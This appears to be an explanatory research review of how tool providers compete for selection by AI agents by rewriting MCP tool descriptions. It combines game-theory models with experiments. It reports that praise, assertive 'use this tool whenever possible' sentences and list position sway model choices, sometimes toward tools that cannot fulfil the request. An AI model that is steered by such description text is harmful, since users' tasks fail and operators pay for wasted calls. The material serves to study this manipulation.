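# Competition among tool providers to be chosen by AI agents through their descriptions: equilibria and welfare effects

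## What do tool providers compete for when an AI agent does the choosing?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are outside programs that fetch a weather forecast, send an email or query a database. The person or company that offers a tool is its provider, and also writes the short description from which agents learn what the tool does. Many tools do much the same job, so an agent often has to choose among several, and it does so largely by reading their descriptions. When an agent calls a tool, the tool's provider gains traffic and sometimes a payment. A provider can improve its chances of being chosen by building a better tool or by writing a more attractive description, and the description is far easier to change.

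It is not obvious who gains when all providers rewrite their descriptions at once. Researchers study this with game theory, which models situations where each party's best choice depends on what the others do, and with experiments in which language models pick tools from lists. Both approaches start from how an agent chooses which tool to call.

### From a request to a tool call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it as open source in November 2024, and the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted it since December 2025. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 700 million downloads of its developer kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025.

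Under MCP, a provider publishes a server, a program that offers one or more tools. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) asked small language models to send a newsletter to all 120 subscribers of a mailing list in one message. The models had two email tools, one limited to 3 recipients per message and the other to 500.

Users or developers first connect the agent to servers that offer email tools, which they find in registries that list tools from many providers. The software around the model then sends each connected server a `tools/list` message and receives its tool definitions in return. Under the current standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition holds a name, a plain-language description, a schema of the tool's inputs and a few optional items. The model reads the definitions alongside the user's request, picks a tool and fills in the inputs, here the recipients,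 subject and text. The software passes these to the server in a `tools/call` message. The server runs the tool and returns a result, and the model either answers the user or makes another call. The standard describes tools as "model-controlled", which means the model can find and call them by itself. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but leaves the design of the interface to each application.

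When a catalogue of tools is large, a search program may draw up a shortlist and pass only those tools to the model. A provider then has to get onto the shortlist and afterwards beat the other tools on it. Shortlists reduce the amount of text the model has to read. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, cite industry guidance that tool definitions can take up many thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure and bill text) before an agent has read a request. Shortlists also keep the number of tools within developers' limits. Microsoft's 2025 survey of MCP servers, *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, noted that OpenAI allowed developers at most 128 tools at a time and advised fewer than 20.

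When many tools can do the job, the harder contest is among the suitable tools on the shortlist, as a calculation by Repantis and colleagues helps to show. Let N be the number of tools in the catalogue, R the number that suit the request and K the length of the shortlist. A random shortlist holds K × R / N suitable tools on average, and once that average reaches 3, the list includes at least one suitable tool 95% of the time or more. With 100 tools, 10 of them suitable, a random shortlist of 30 is long enough to reach that average. A good search would put all 10 on the list, and they would still have to compete with each other to be chosen.

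Providers compete for calls from the agent. Some tools charge per use, including the Amazon and Instagram data tools that Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used to build an experimental market in *Toolflation*. Other tools bring customers to the service they connect to. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls through OpenAI in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, and that Resend, an email-sending service, passed one million calls in a single month.

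### How many rivals a tool has

Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected 368,754 server listings from 17 marketplaces. Many were duplicates, and the listings represented 124,267 separate projects, whose code yielded about 1.33 million tools. The official MCP Registry is much smaller. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found 21,643 servers there in August 2026. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, that registry hosts only metadata that points to software providers keep elsewhere.

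Tang, Chen and Xiao sorted these tools into 58,915 narrow capabilities to see how many are rivals. Of the tools they could place, 98.5% shared a capability with at least one other tool, and 74.1% with at least 20. For example, 18 tools from different servers send a message through Gmail. Some of the projects behind those 18 had been updated within the past 15 days or so, while others had not been updated for as long as 480 days. An AI judge rated only 85% of sampled pairs within a capability as comparable, so the counts of alternatives are somewhat high. About a quarter of the capabilities had a single tool. Those tools have no competitor, so their descriptions matter only for whether an agent recognises them as useful.

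### What a provider can change and what an agent can see

In the newsletter example, the provider with the limit of 3 recipients could raise it to 500, which would take engineering work and probably more sending capacity every month. Or it could add a sentence of praise to the tool's description. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, point out that common ways of connecting models to tools show the model a name, a description and the inputs, and that nothing constrains the content of the description. They call the cost of such an edit negligible, although some edits increased a tool's use several-fold.

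Listings change often. Among servers with more than one version in the official registry, Kraishan found that 51.1% had changed what they advertised between versions, and that 40.6% had done so silently. Some of those changes must reflect new functions, so the figures show that listings can change easily, but not how many providers exaggerate.

An agent has little to check a description against before it calls a tool. An MCP tool definition has no field for price, past success or how often the server is down. It can carry annotations about how the tool behaves, but under the standard, the software around the model must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The server may also be unavailable. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that of 179 server addresses tried from two registries, covering both popular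 and obscure servers, 76 accepted a connection and the rest timed out or returned errors. After a failed call, an agent may well call the same server again in a later session unless the operator keeps a record. Tang, Bai and colleagues gave their agents each question in a fresh session because, they argue, deployed agents receive their tasks that way.

Website owners have long adapted their pages to rank higher in search results, a practice known as search engine optimisation. Its successor, generative engine optimisation (GEO), is the rewriting of content so that AI systems choose, cite or recommend it more often. Rewriting tool descriptions is a special case of GEO in which fewer options are selected. Repantis and colleagues observe that search engines served people who could scan a page of results and discard the useless ones. An agent that needs to send an email, by contrast, may call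 only one tool, and the user may never see the alternatives.

### The contest as a game

Game theory describes such a contest by its players, their strategies (the options open to each) and their payoffs (what each ends up with). The players here are the providers. In the simplest version, which Wang sets out in an appendix, all tools work equally well, and each provider either keeps a plain description or rewrites it at a cost. The agent is not a player. It follows a fixed selection rule, which turns a set of descriptions into a probability for each tool. Wang's rule gives each wording q a weight f(q) and selects tools in proportion to their weights:

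σᵢ = f(qᵢ) / Σⱼ f(qⱼ)

Provider i's selection share, σᵢ, is the fraction of all choices that go to its tool. If all the traffic is worth r and the wording costs c(qᵢ), the provider's payoff is rσᵢ − c(qᵢ).

In a hypothetical example, two providers, A and B, compete for traffic worth $100 a month. A rewritten description has four times the weight of a plain one and costs $10 a month to write and maintain.

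| | B stays plain | B rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays plain** | A $50, B $50 | A $20, B $70 |
| **A rewrites** | A $70, B $20 | A $40, B $40 |

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. If B stays plain, A earns $70 by rewriting and $50 by staying plain. If B rewrites, A earns $40 by rewriting and $20 by staying plain. So A's best response is to rewrite in either case, and the same holds for B. When both rewrite, neither can earn more by changing strategy alone, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. But each earns only $40, and each would earn $50 if both stayed plain. The equilibrium is therefore Pareto-dominated, which means that some other outcome would leave at least one player better off and none worse off.

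The trap depends on rewriting being cheap. In this example, a rewrite earns a provider an extra $30 whatever its rival does, so neither provider would rewrite its description if doing so cost $35. In practice, editing a few hundred characters of text costs almost nothing.

### Who gains and who loses

The table shows only the effects on providers. A fuller assessment needs to consider separately the effects on users, providers and the agent's operator, who runs the agent and pays for its computing. The user and the operator are sometimes the same person, as when a programmer runs a coding agent on their own subscription.

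Task success, the share of requests that the chosen tool fulfils, measures how well users fare. Tang, Bai and colleagues write c(t, q) = 1 if tool t can answer question q and 0 if it cannot. If a(q) is the tool the agent chose for question q, task success is the average of c(a(q), q) over all questions. They could compute it exactly because they had run every tool on every question. They count a question as lost when the chosen tool could not answer it but another tool could have. Questions that no tool can answer also lower task success, but the agent could not avoid those failures by choosing differently.

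Each provider earns the value of its selections minus what it spends on rewriting its description. In the example, the providers' joint income is $100 if neither rewrites, $90 if one does and $80 if both do. Rewriting only moves selections from one provider to another, so as a group they lose exactly what they spend on it. This holds as long as descriptions affect which provider gets a call but not the total number of calls. If better descriptions led agents to use tools for tasks they would otherwise skip, all the providers could gain.

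The operator pays for tokens and for failed calls. Every tool definition in the model's context uses tokens on each request, whether or not the agent calls the tool, so longer descriptions from all providers raise the bill for everyone who connects to them. Results use tokens too. In Microsoft's survey, half of the tools returned 98 tokens or fewer, while one returned 557,766 on average, more than GPT-5's context window could hold. Failures can be hard to spot. GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of 5,983 results that carried no error flag as describing an error. An automated tester made those calls, often without the logins that a real user would have, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

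A change in which tool the agent selects can affect providers, users and operators differently. Suppose two email tools can both reach 500 recipients and are otherwise identical. If one provider rewrites its description and takes most of the traffic, the newsletter still goes out to all 120 subscribers. The user loses nothing, and the rewrite only redistributes gains from one provider to the other. Now suppose the provider with the limit of 3 recipients rewrites its description and wins the call. The newsletter doesn't go out as the user asked, although another tool on the list could have sent it. The winning provider's gain does not make up for this loss. If the agent notices the failure and tries the other tool, the user may still get the newsletter sent, but the operator pays for two calls. If the agent doesn't notice, the user bears the loss.

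Rewriting can also help users. A provider that adds "maximum recipients per message: 500" to a vague description may win a call from a tool that would have failed. Treating rival tools as identical is an idealisation. Tang, Chen and Xiao found that, in 60% of the capabilities they examined, some rival projects were actively maintained and others were not. Moving calls from a maintained tool to a neglected one with the same stated function may therefore be harmless today but harm users once the neglected tool stops working. In the market studied by Tang, Bai and colleagues, whether users lost anything depended on which AI model wrote the descriptions.

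## How much does the wording of a description change which tool gets picked?

A provider has a reason to rewrite its description only if the new wording changes what agents pick. Researchers can test this by offering a model two tools that differ only in their descriptions. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on 17 models in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (an earlier version was titled *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*).

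### Edited descriptions against plain ones

Faghih and colleagues started from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of how well models call tools. Each case pairs a request with one tool that can serve it. They added a second tool to each case, with the same inputs as the original but an edited description. They listed it before the original in one run and after it in another, to cancel out any preference for position. A tool scored in a case if the model called it with correct inputs and never with incorrect ones. A model can call both tools in one answer, so the two scores may add up to more than 100%.

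They first tested the edits on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The single edit with the largest effect was a sentence that called the tool the most effective one and urged the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used tools with this wording up to seven times as often as identical tools with unedited descriptions. Saying that the tool was actively maintained, or mentioning a company such as OpenAI or Google, also increased its use considerably. When several edits were combined in one description, both models used the tool more than ten times as often as the same tool with its original description.

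In a real market, rivals can also edit their descriptions, so Faghih and colleagues tested the best edit of each type and the combined edit against each other on all 17 models. The assertive sentence and the combined edit still worked best. Claims of active maintenance were especially effective on proprietary models. Larger models and models trained to reason were affected much like the others, so greater capability alone did not prevent this.

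Those models all predate the paper, which appeared in November 2025. Wang later repeated two of the edits on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, as a check before the main experiments in *Advertising to Agents*. The assertive sentence raised the edited tool's selection share by 49 percentage points for nano and 38 for mini, and a fixed version of the combined edit raised it by 49 and 42.5. An even split would be 50%, so a 49-point rise means nano chose the edited tool nearly every time.

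Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *ToolTweak* that automatically rewriting a tool's name and description raised its selection share among five equivalent tools from about 20% to as much as 81%. The effect varied widely by model, and with Llama 3.1 the share reached only 34%.

### Praise that carries no information

An assertive sentence mixes praise with something close to an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. Wang's main experiment isolates the praise. Both tools' descriptions stated the tool's function in the same words. Wang then added praise, a checkable specification, or both to one description, and used neutral filler to even out the lengths. A script confirmed that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities.

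The model then saw a request and the two listings, and had to call exactly one tool. Every trial ran with the listings in both orders. Wang preregistered this part, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. The main analysis used eleven kinds of task, such as weather forecasts and web searches. Wang held back three more kinds until the analysis was final, then ran them once.

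The table gives the change in selection share, in percentage points, when one tool's description gained the wording in question.

| Added wording | Example | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
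| Promised outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four together | | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable specification | "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |

When a tool's description combined all four kinds of praise, nano chose that tool 96% of the time, up from 53%, and mini chose it 90% of the time, up from 47%. The gains were smaller on the sealed tasks, at 35 percentage points for nano and 31 for mini. On those tasks, no single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect after Wang corrected for multiple comparisons, but there were too few tasks to detect effects smaller than roughly 16 to 26 points.

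These preregistered results cover two small models and lists of two tools. For budget reasons, mini's praise trials used only three of the eleven main tasks. Wang also calls the results provisional because independent raters had not yet checked whether any praise phrase made a verifiable claim. Dropping phrases could still change the numbers, but the verdicts were the same when Wang kept them all.

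A description with a checkable specification, such as a measurement of the provider's forecast grid, did about as well as one with a single superlative, such as "world-class". The superlative did 3 points better with nano, and the specification did less than half a point better with mini, but both differences were well within the margin of error.

The models responded to useful information when it settled the choice. In a separate check, Wang gave one tool a stated capability that the task needed and the rival a worse one. The better tool's share rose by 43 points for nano, about as much as with stacked praise, and by 50 points for mini, somewhat more than with stacked praise. The forecast request, however, did not require a 9 km grid, and that specification did not determine which tool could serve it. When the facts did not settle the choice, praise and facts had about the same effect.

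Wang's earlier exploratory experiments, which were not preregistered, extend the comparison to more models. Each trialc offered a sales-heavy description and a neutral one for the same tool. DeepSeek-V3 chose the sales-heavy version in about 95% of trials, o4-mini in 92%, each of the GPT-5.4 models in around 80%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 68%. All five models favored the sales-heavy version, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret because the sales text was also longer and used words such as "fastest", and Wang had picked tasks on which earlier runs showed large effects.

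None of the four kinds of praise moved Claude's choices by more than 3 points when Wang added them one at a time. Its overall preference for sales copy may still be stronger than the measured 68%, because it tended to pick whichever tool came second, which pulled the average towards an even split. On the two tasks where that tendency was weak, it chose the sales-heavy tool in 89% of trials.

In one exploratory test, Wang compared Brave Search's description with DuckDuckGo's, both taken from live registries. GPT-5.4-mini chose Brave in 39 of 40 trials, while Claude chose each equally often. The two services differ in brand and function as well as wording, so this is weak evidence about the effect of wording alone.

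### From selection shares to kappa

A gain of 43 percentage points describes one experiment well but generalizes poorly to others. A tool that starts at 70% cannot gain 43 points, and a tool in a list of ten can't be expected to gain the same amount as a tool in a list of two. Wang therefore converts the shares into an odds ratio, written κ (kappa).

The odds of an event with probability σ are σ / (1 − σ). A tool with a share of 90% has odds of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, meaning that agents choose it nine times for every time they choose the rival. At 47%, the odds are 0.47 / 0.53, or about 0.89. For GPT-5.4-mini, stacked praise therefore multiplied the odds by

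κ = (0.90 / 0.10) / (0.47 / 0.53) ≈ 10

Suppose each description has a weight f(q) and tools are chosen in proportion to their weights, as in the selection rule. With two tools, the odds of choosing the first are f(q₁) / f(q₂). Adding praise to only the first description multiplies those odds by f(praised) / f(plain), which is κ. In the hypothetical contest between providers A and B, a rewritten description had four times the weight of a plain one, so κ was 4. Wang's estimates of κ for stacked praise on the main tasks are 10 for mini and 23 for nano.

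Near 100%, though, a small change in share changes the odds a lot. Going from 90% to 95% more than doubles the odds, from 9 to 19, so the plausible range for κ is wide, from 6 to 21 for mini and from 14 to 48 for nano. On the sealed tasks, the estimates fell to about 5 for mini and 6 for nano.

We can also use κ to predict the effect of praise in a longer list. If one tool out of N has praise in its description and the others are plain, its share should be κ / (κ + N − 1). For κ = 10, this is 91% in a list of two, 71% in a list of five and 53% in a list of ten. Wang uses the same rule to work out when praise is worth its cost to a provider.

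The prediction assumes that κ stays the same whatever else is on the list, and Wang's data cast some doubt on this. For nano, κ was about 5 when the praised tool came first and about 130 when it came second. This must be partly because a tool in first place already got most of the choices. But a rule with one fixed weight per description would produce the same κ in both places, so the rule holds at best as an average over positions. In exploratory lists of five tools, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini chose the sales-heavy tool in every trial, and Claude chose it in 47%, against 20% by chance. Those lists didn't use the stacked praise of the preregistered study, so the figures can't confirm or refute the formula, but they suggest that adding plain rivals doesn't necessarily reduce the advantage much.

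### List position and other uneven preferences

Some of the largest effects come from a tool's position in the list rather than its wording. When Wang gave two tools identical descriptions, nano and mini each picked the first one about 86% of the time, a lead of about 72 percentage points over the second. In exploratory trials with two neutral descriptions, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek-V3 also favoured the first tool, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second 79% of the time. A provider that could pay for a position in the list would therefore need to know which model was choosing.

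Praise can affect the choice more than position does. A tool listed second with stacked praise drew 98% of nano's choices, compared with 76% for a plain tool listed first. For mini, the two shares were about equal, at 82% and 86%. Position mattered most when the descriptions gave the model little other basis for choosing, and it had no effect on nano when a limit on coverage determined the choice.

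Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, found a similar pattern before editing any descriptions. They assembled ten groups of five real tools that do the same job, such as translation or weather forecasting, and wrote 100 requests for each group that any of its five tools could handle. Seven models chose a tool for each request five times, with the list rotated so that every tool came first once.

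To measure how uneven the choices were, Blankenstein and colleagues compared each tool's share Pᵢ with the even share 1/K, where K is the number of tools:

δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

δ is the fraction of choices that would have to move to another tool to make the shares equal. If one tool out of five received 60% of choices and the others 10% each, δ would be 0.4. The highest possible value for five tools is 0.8. Averaged over the ten groups, δ ran from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same measure for positions in the list ran from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek. Models tended to choose by position when no tool in a group was a clear favourite, much as in Wang's trials.

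Most of the newer models in the set favoured the same tools, so if one model seldom picks a provider's tool, the others may seldom pick it too. Comparing the models' choices with an even split is reasonable only if the tools are interchangeable, but Blankenstein and colleagues grouped tools by function and did not compare their speed or reliability in use.

Blankenstein and colleagues then looked for features that could explain the preferences. The best predictor was how close a tool's description was in meaning to the user's request. Promotional wording showed little consistent influence, which seems at odds with the experiments of Faghih and Wang. The difference may be due to method. Blankenstein and colleagues correlated features across 50 existing tools, whose descriptions differed in many ways at once, while Faghih and Wang added particular phrases and held the rest constant. A correlation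 across 50 tools can easily miss the effect of praise, especially if few of the descriptions contained much of it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that praise explains today's uneven market shares. A linear model with all seven of their features accounted for less than 40% of the variation.

Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group shifted about a third of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices. The effect varied widely, from a reversed preference in some groups to almost no change in others.

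A provider may also benefit from text that the agent saw in training but does not read when choosing a tool. Blankenstein and colleagues continued training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens filled with the listing of a single language-detection tool. The tool's share of selections rose from 0.6% to 12.8% with no change to its description, but remained below the 20% it would have had in an even split.

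### When the praised tool cannot do the job

In some of Wang's trials, including the newsletter example, the praised tool was unsuited to the request. Its description always stated the relevant limit next to the praise, while the capable rival had a plain description.

In some trials the limit was on coverage, as when a user asked for a forecast for Nairobi and the praised tool covered only the United States. Neither nano nor mini ever chose the wrong tool in these trials, whether or not its description praised it. Nano was tested on eight such tasks, including one sealed task, but mini was tested on only one.

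When the limit was instead a number too small for the task, stacked praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51% on the four main tasks of this kind, and mini's from 0% to 21% on the two it faced. The table shows how nano's results varied by task, including the two sealed tasks.

| Task | What the user needed | Limit of the praised tool and its rival | Wrong choices without praise | Wrong choices with stacked praise |
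|---|---|---|---|---|
| File management | a 300 MB file | 5 MB, 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| Web search | 15 sources | 5 results, 20 results | 8% | 68% |
| Code execution (sealed) | a 5-minute run | 10 seconds, 30 minutes | 8% | 50% |
| Calendar booking | 40 attendees | 5, 100 | 5% | 35% |
| Email | 120 recipients | 3, 500 | 0% | 20% |
| Data analysis (sealed) | 250,000 rows | 1,000, 10 million | 3% | 13% |

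Praise seems to have done the most harm where the comparison took some work. The model had to convert megabytes to gigabytes or minutes to seconds, or to notice that 5 search results fall short of 15. Without praise, nano still got most of these comparisons right, except in file management. Wang acknowledges that six tasks are too few to establish what made some of them harder. Mini failed only at web search, where praise raised its rate of wrong choices from 0% to 43%.

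Wang noticed the contrast between coverage and numbers after seeing the data. The preregistered test pooled both kinds of limit, and in it stacked praise raised wrong choices by 13 points for nano and 14 for mini. The rule Wang set in advance also required at least two kinds of praise to have a significant effect on their own. By that rule, the hypothesis held for mini but not for nano on the main tasks.

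The reassuring result on coverage has one exception. In an exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a sales-heavy tool with the wrong coverage in 18% of trials, while three other models never did. This might be due to its strong preference for the second position rather than the sales language, but the reported figures do not separate the two effects.

### Persuasion is not yet loss

Almost all of these experiments change one description and leave the rival's alone, so they measure what a provider gains by rewriting first. That gain explains why providers are tempted to rewrite, but not what the market looks like after they all have. If both tools carry the same praise, the two weights in Wang's selection rule are equal again and the 43-point difference disappears. Faghih and colleagues came closer to such a market by testing different edits against each other, but the tools were identical,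 so the choice between them could not have left any user worse off.

Wang's trials with unfit tools do count choices that would fail a user. But Wang chose each pair so that one tool would fall short, and only that tool's description contained praise, so the 51% is a rate for that arrangement. An estimate of the loss in a real registry would also depend on how often weak tools have the more flattering descriptions, and whether capable rivals can win the calls back by adding praise of their own. It would also need to account for providers that leave an awkward limit out of the description, since agents can't compare limits that aren't stated.

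## Why does every provider join in, even if all would gain by abstaining?

A provider that adds praise to its description wins calls that would have gone to its rivals, and they can respond by adding praise too. In the example with providers A and B, both rewrote their descriptions and each earned $40 instead of $50. Wang proves a similar result for any number of providers.

### Ten providers with identical tools

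Suppose N providers face the same choice as A and B: keep a plain description for free, or pay a fixed cost c for one with κ times the weight. All the traffic together is worth r. If m providers rewrite, the weights add up to κm + N − m, so the selection shares are

each rewriter: κ / (κm + N − m)

each abstainer: 1 / (κm + N − m)

The table uses N = 10 and κ = 10, which is close to Wang's estimate for stacked praise with GPT-5.4-mini.

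| Providers that have rewritten | Share of each rewriter | Share of each abstainer | Gain in share if one more rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 10% | 42.6 points |
| 1 | 52.6% | 5.3% | 30.5 points |
| 5 | 18.2% | 1.8% | 13.8 points |
| 9 | 11.0% | 1.1% | 8.9 points |
| 10 | 10% | | |

If ten providers equally share traffic worth $1,000 a month, each gets $100. The first to rewrite its description takes more than half of the traffic. Once nine have rewritten theirs, the tenth gets only 1.1%, or $11. Rewriting would bring it back to $100, so it will rewrite if that costs less than $89. All ten then get $100 again, minus what they spend on rewriting.

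In general, nobody wants to be the only abstainer as long as r/N − c is at least r / (κ(N − 1) + 1). Rearranged, the condition is

c ≤ (r/N) × (κ − 1)(N − 1) / (κ(N − 1) + 1)

The second factor is the highest cost of rewriting that providers will accept, as a fraction of an equal share. Here it is 81/91, or 89%. Below that cost, it is a Nash equilibrium for every provider to rewrite, even though all of them would be better off if none did.

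The last column of the table supports the stronger conclusion that rewriting is a dominant strategy, meaning that a provider gains from it whatever its rivals do. A provider gains least from rewriting when all its rivals have already done so. If it gains even then, it gains in every other case too. The same reasoning works for any number of providers and any κ above 1.

The result does not depend on agents being very sensitive to praise. With κ = 4.6, Wang's lower estimate for GPT-5.4-mini on the sealed tasks, each of ten providers would pay up to 76% of an equal share for a rewrite. If a rewrite raised the odds of being chosen by only 10%, each would pay up to 8%, or about $8 a month in this example. Since a rewrite costs so little, κ could be far lower in long lists than in lists of two and every provider would still rewrite, even though all would gain by abstaining.

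Some providers would stay out if rewriting their descriptions cost enough. At $200 a month, only three of the ten would do it, because a fourth would gain traffic worth about $190.

### When providers choose how much to spend

Wang's providers either rewrite their descriptions or leave them alone. Real providers could also pay for consultants or test hundreds of versions on different models. Economists call this kind of spending rent seeking, which means using resources to win a transfer rather than to produce something. In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), Gordon Tullock argued that such spending is a loss to society even when the transfer only moves money around. Anne Krueger named the practice in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which dealt with firms competing for import licences.

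Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking*, from 1980, supplies the standard model. Each contestant's chance of winning is its own spending divided by everybody's spending. For tools, this means that a provider that spends xᵢ gets a selection share of xᵢ / X, where X is the total. If the traffic is worth V, the provider's payoff is

V × xᵢ / X − xᵢ

A provider should keep spending until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar of traffic, which happens when V(X − xᵢ) / X² = 1. If all N providers spend the same amount x, then X = Nx, and solving for x gives

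x = V(N − 1) / N²

With ten providers competing for traffic worth $1,000, each spends $90. Together they spend $900, or 90% of the traffic's value. Each gets traffic worth $100 and keeps $10 after its spending.

No provider can do better by changing only its own budget. With the other nine spending $810 in total, a provider that cut its budget to $50 would get 5.8% of the traffic and keep about $8, while one that raised its budget to $150 would get 15.6% and keep about $6. Total spending would rise with the number of providers, from half of the prize with two to 99% with a hundred.

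The 90% figure depends on how strongly agents respond to spending. Tullock's model also allows shares to be proportional to x raised to a power s. When s is below 1, doubling the budget less than doubles a provider's weight, and equilibrium spending is s times what it would be at s = 1. With s = ½, the ten providers would spend 45% of the prize. The experiments described so far compare fixed wordings, not budgets, so they provide no estimate of s for tool descriptions.

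### When an AI writes the description for almost nothing

AI makes persuasive text much cheaper, but in Tullock's contest this doesn't reduce spending. If the price of persuasion halves, each provider buys twice as much and still spends $90.

Spending falls only if there is a limit to how much persuasion providers can usefully buy. There probably is one for tool descriptions, because they are short. In *Toolflation*, Tang and colleagues kept to the 300-character limit of the store their tools came from. Once every provider has the most attractive 300 characters its AI can write, spending more on the text brings in no more traffic. Providers then face a choice close to the one in Wang's game, with a very small c. If a rewrite costs $1 a month, the ten providers together waste $10 instead of $900.

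AI sellers also seem ready to join in with little encouragement. Tang and colleagues told each seller agent in one sentence that its objective was to be selected more often in the next round and that it could replace or keep its description. The prompt did not suggest exaggerating or ask for honesty. Sellers on all five models tested rewrote their descriptions in most rounds.

Users could lose more than the providers, who have so little money at stake. Equal praise for every tool cancels out, but false claims can send calls to the wrong tool. Suppose a capable tool's description has four times the weight of a weak tool's because it lists a function that the weak tool lacks. The capable tool gets 80% of the calls. If the weak tool's provider copies the claim, which costs almost nothing, the weights become equal and the weak tool's share rises from 20% to 50%. For every 100 requests that need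 the function, 30 more then go to a tool that cannot provide it.

### Who pays for longer descriptions

Operators also pay for the text that providers add, an expense the providers' payoffs leave out. If an agent is connected to 100 tools and each provider adds 40 tokens of praise to its description, the model has 4,000 more tokens to read each time the software sends it the definitions. Over a task with 25 such steps, that is 100,000 tokens. Operators can reduce the bill by caching text that doesn't change, but cached text still takes up room in the context window, which limits how much a model can read at once.

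Each provider causes a hundredth of this cost but pays none of it. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. This gives a provider one less reason to hold back, so it would add the 40 tokens even if they won it only a handful of calls.

Longer contexts may also make agents perform worse. Microsoft cites studies in which large sets of tools lowered performance by up to 85% for some models, and long tool results by up to 91%. These figures date from 2025 or earlier and measure the effects of the number of tools and the length of results, so they don't show how much harm longer descriptions do. Most servers in Microsoft's survey offered four tools or fewer, though the largest offered 256.

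A character limit caps the number of tokens the descriptions can take up. At the usual estimate of four characters per token, 300 characters is about 75 tokens, so 100 descriptions could take up at most about 7,500.

### How gains shrink as more rivals rewrite

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured what happens as more rivals optimise their text, though for products and web pages rather than tools. They tested ways of rewriting text so that a language model would cite it earlier in its answer. In the shopping tests, the model read up to ten product descriptions and recommended five.

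A lone adopter gained little. With GPT-4o-mini, the best method, which put a summary for the language model at the top of the text, moved retail products up by an average of 0.36 places. In 61% of cases the product's place did not change. Only 3 of 54 cases showed a significant improvement, all in shopping, and no method helped significantly with Claude 3.5 Haiku. By contrast, placing a retail product first in the text that GPT-4o-mini read moved it up 2.77 places.

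Puerto and colleagues then increased the number of adopters from one to ten, using the two best methods on retail products and video games. The average gain per adopter fell steadily towards zero. Part of this fall is unavoidable, because products cannot all move up in the same ranking. The same limit applies to tools. In the ten-provider example, a provider that rewrites its description is 42.6 points above an equal share when it is the only one to do so, 8.2 points above it when five have rewritten, and level with it when all ten have.

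Providers still have an incentive to rewrite their descriptions even when the gain falls to zero. That zero is the difference between a market where everyone rewrites and one where nobody does, but a single provider controls only its own description. If it alone abstained in the example, it would lose 8.9 of its 10 points.

Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide figures for this second comparison in *Beyond the Vacuum*. They gave a language model a question and five web pages, and measured each page's visibility by how much of the answer cited it, with more weight on the opening sentences. With five pages, an equal share is about 20. They rewrote between zero and four of a page's rivals, using a mixture of methods. The table shows the page's visibility when gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers.

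| What the page's owner does | No rivals rewrite | Average over all levels of rewriting by rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the page alone | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Adds statistics | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| Uses AgenticGEO, an earlier automated method | 28.0 | 25.2 |
| Uses a method that reads the rivals' pages first | 32.6 | 29.9 |

Owners do worse when rivals rewrite too, whichever method they use and even if they do nothing. But the advantage of rewriting over doing nothing barely changes, going from about 3 points to nearly 4 for adding statistics and from 12.6 to 11.9 for the method that reads rivals' pages. With a different model, Llama 3.3, the advantage of reading rivals' pages shrinks more, from 9.4 points to 6.7, but remains large.

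When all four rivals had rewritten, pages improved with a single technique ended up below the 20 points an unrewritten page had at the start. Owners were still better off rewriting than abstaining, but worse off than if nobody had rewritten. Wang's model predicts this pattern, though the rivals here often used stronger methods than the page did.

Reading the rivals' pages made the best method more resilient. Its visibility fell by only 11.4% as the number of rewritten rivals rose from none to four, but none of those rivals used the method. Five pages cannot all hold 30% of one answer, so if every owner adopted the method, their pages would average about 20% again.

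Rewriting also changed the pages' content. A language model rated their faithfulness at 8.3 without rewriting and 4.9 with the best method. Sourirajan and colleagues point out that the rating measures departure from the original page, so correct additions lower it as well as invented ones. Longer text was not always an advantage. With gpt-oss-120b and no rewritten rivals, shortening a page to about half its length worked better than any other single technique.

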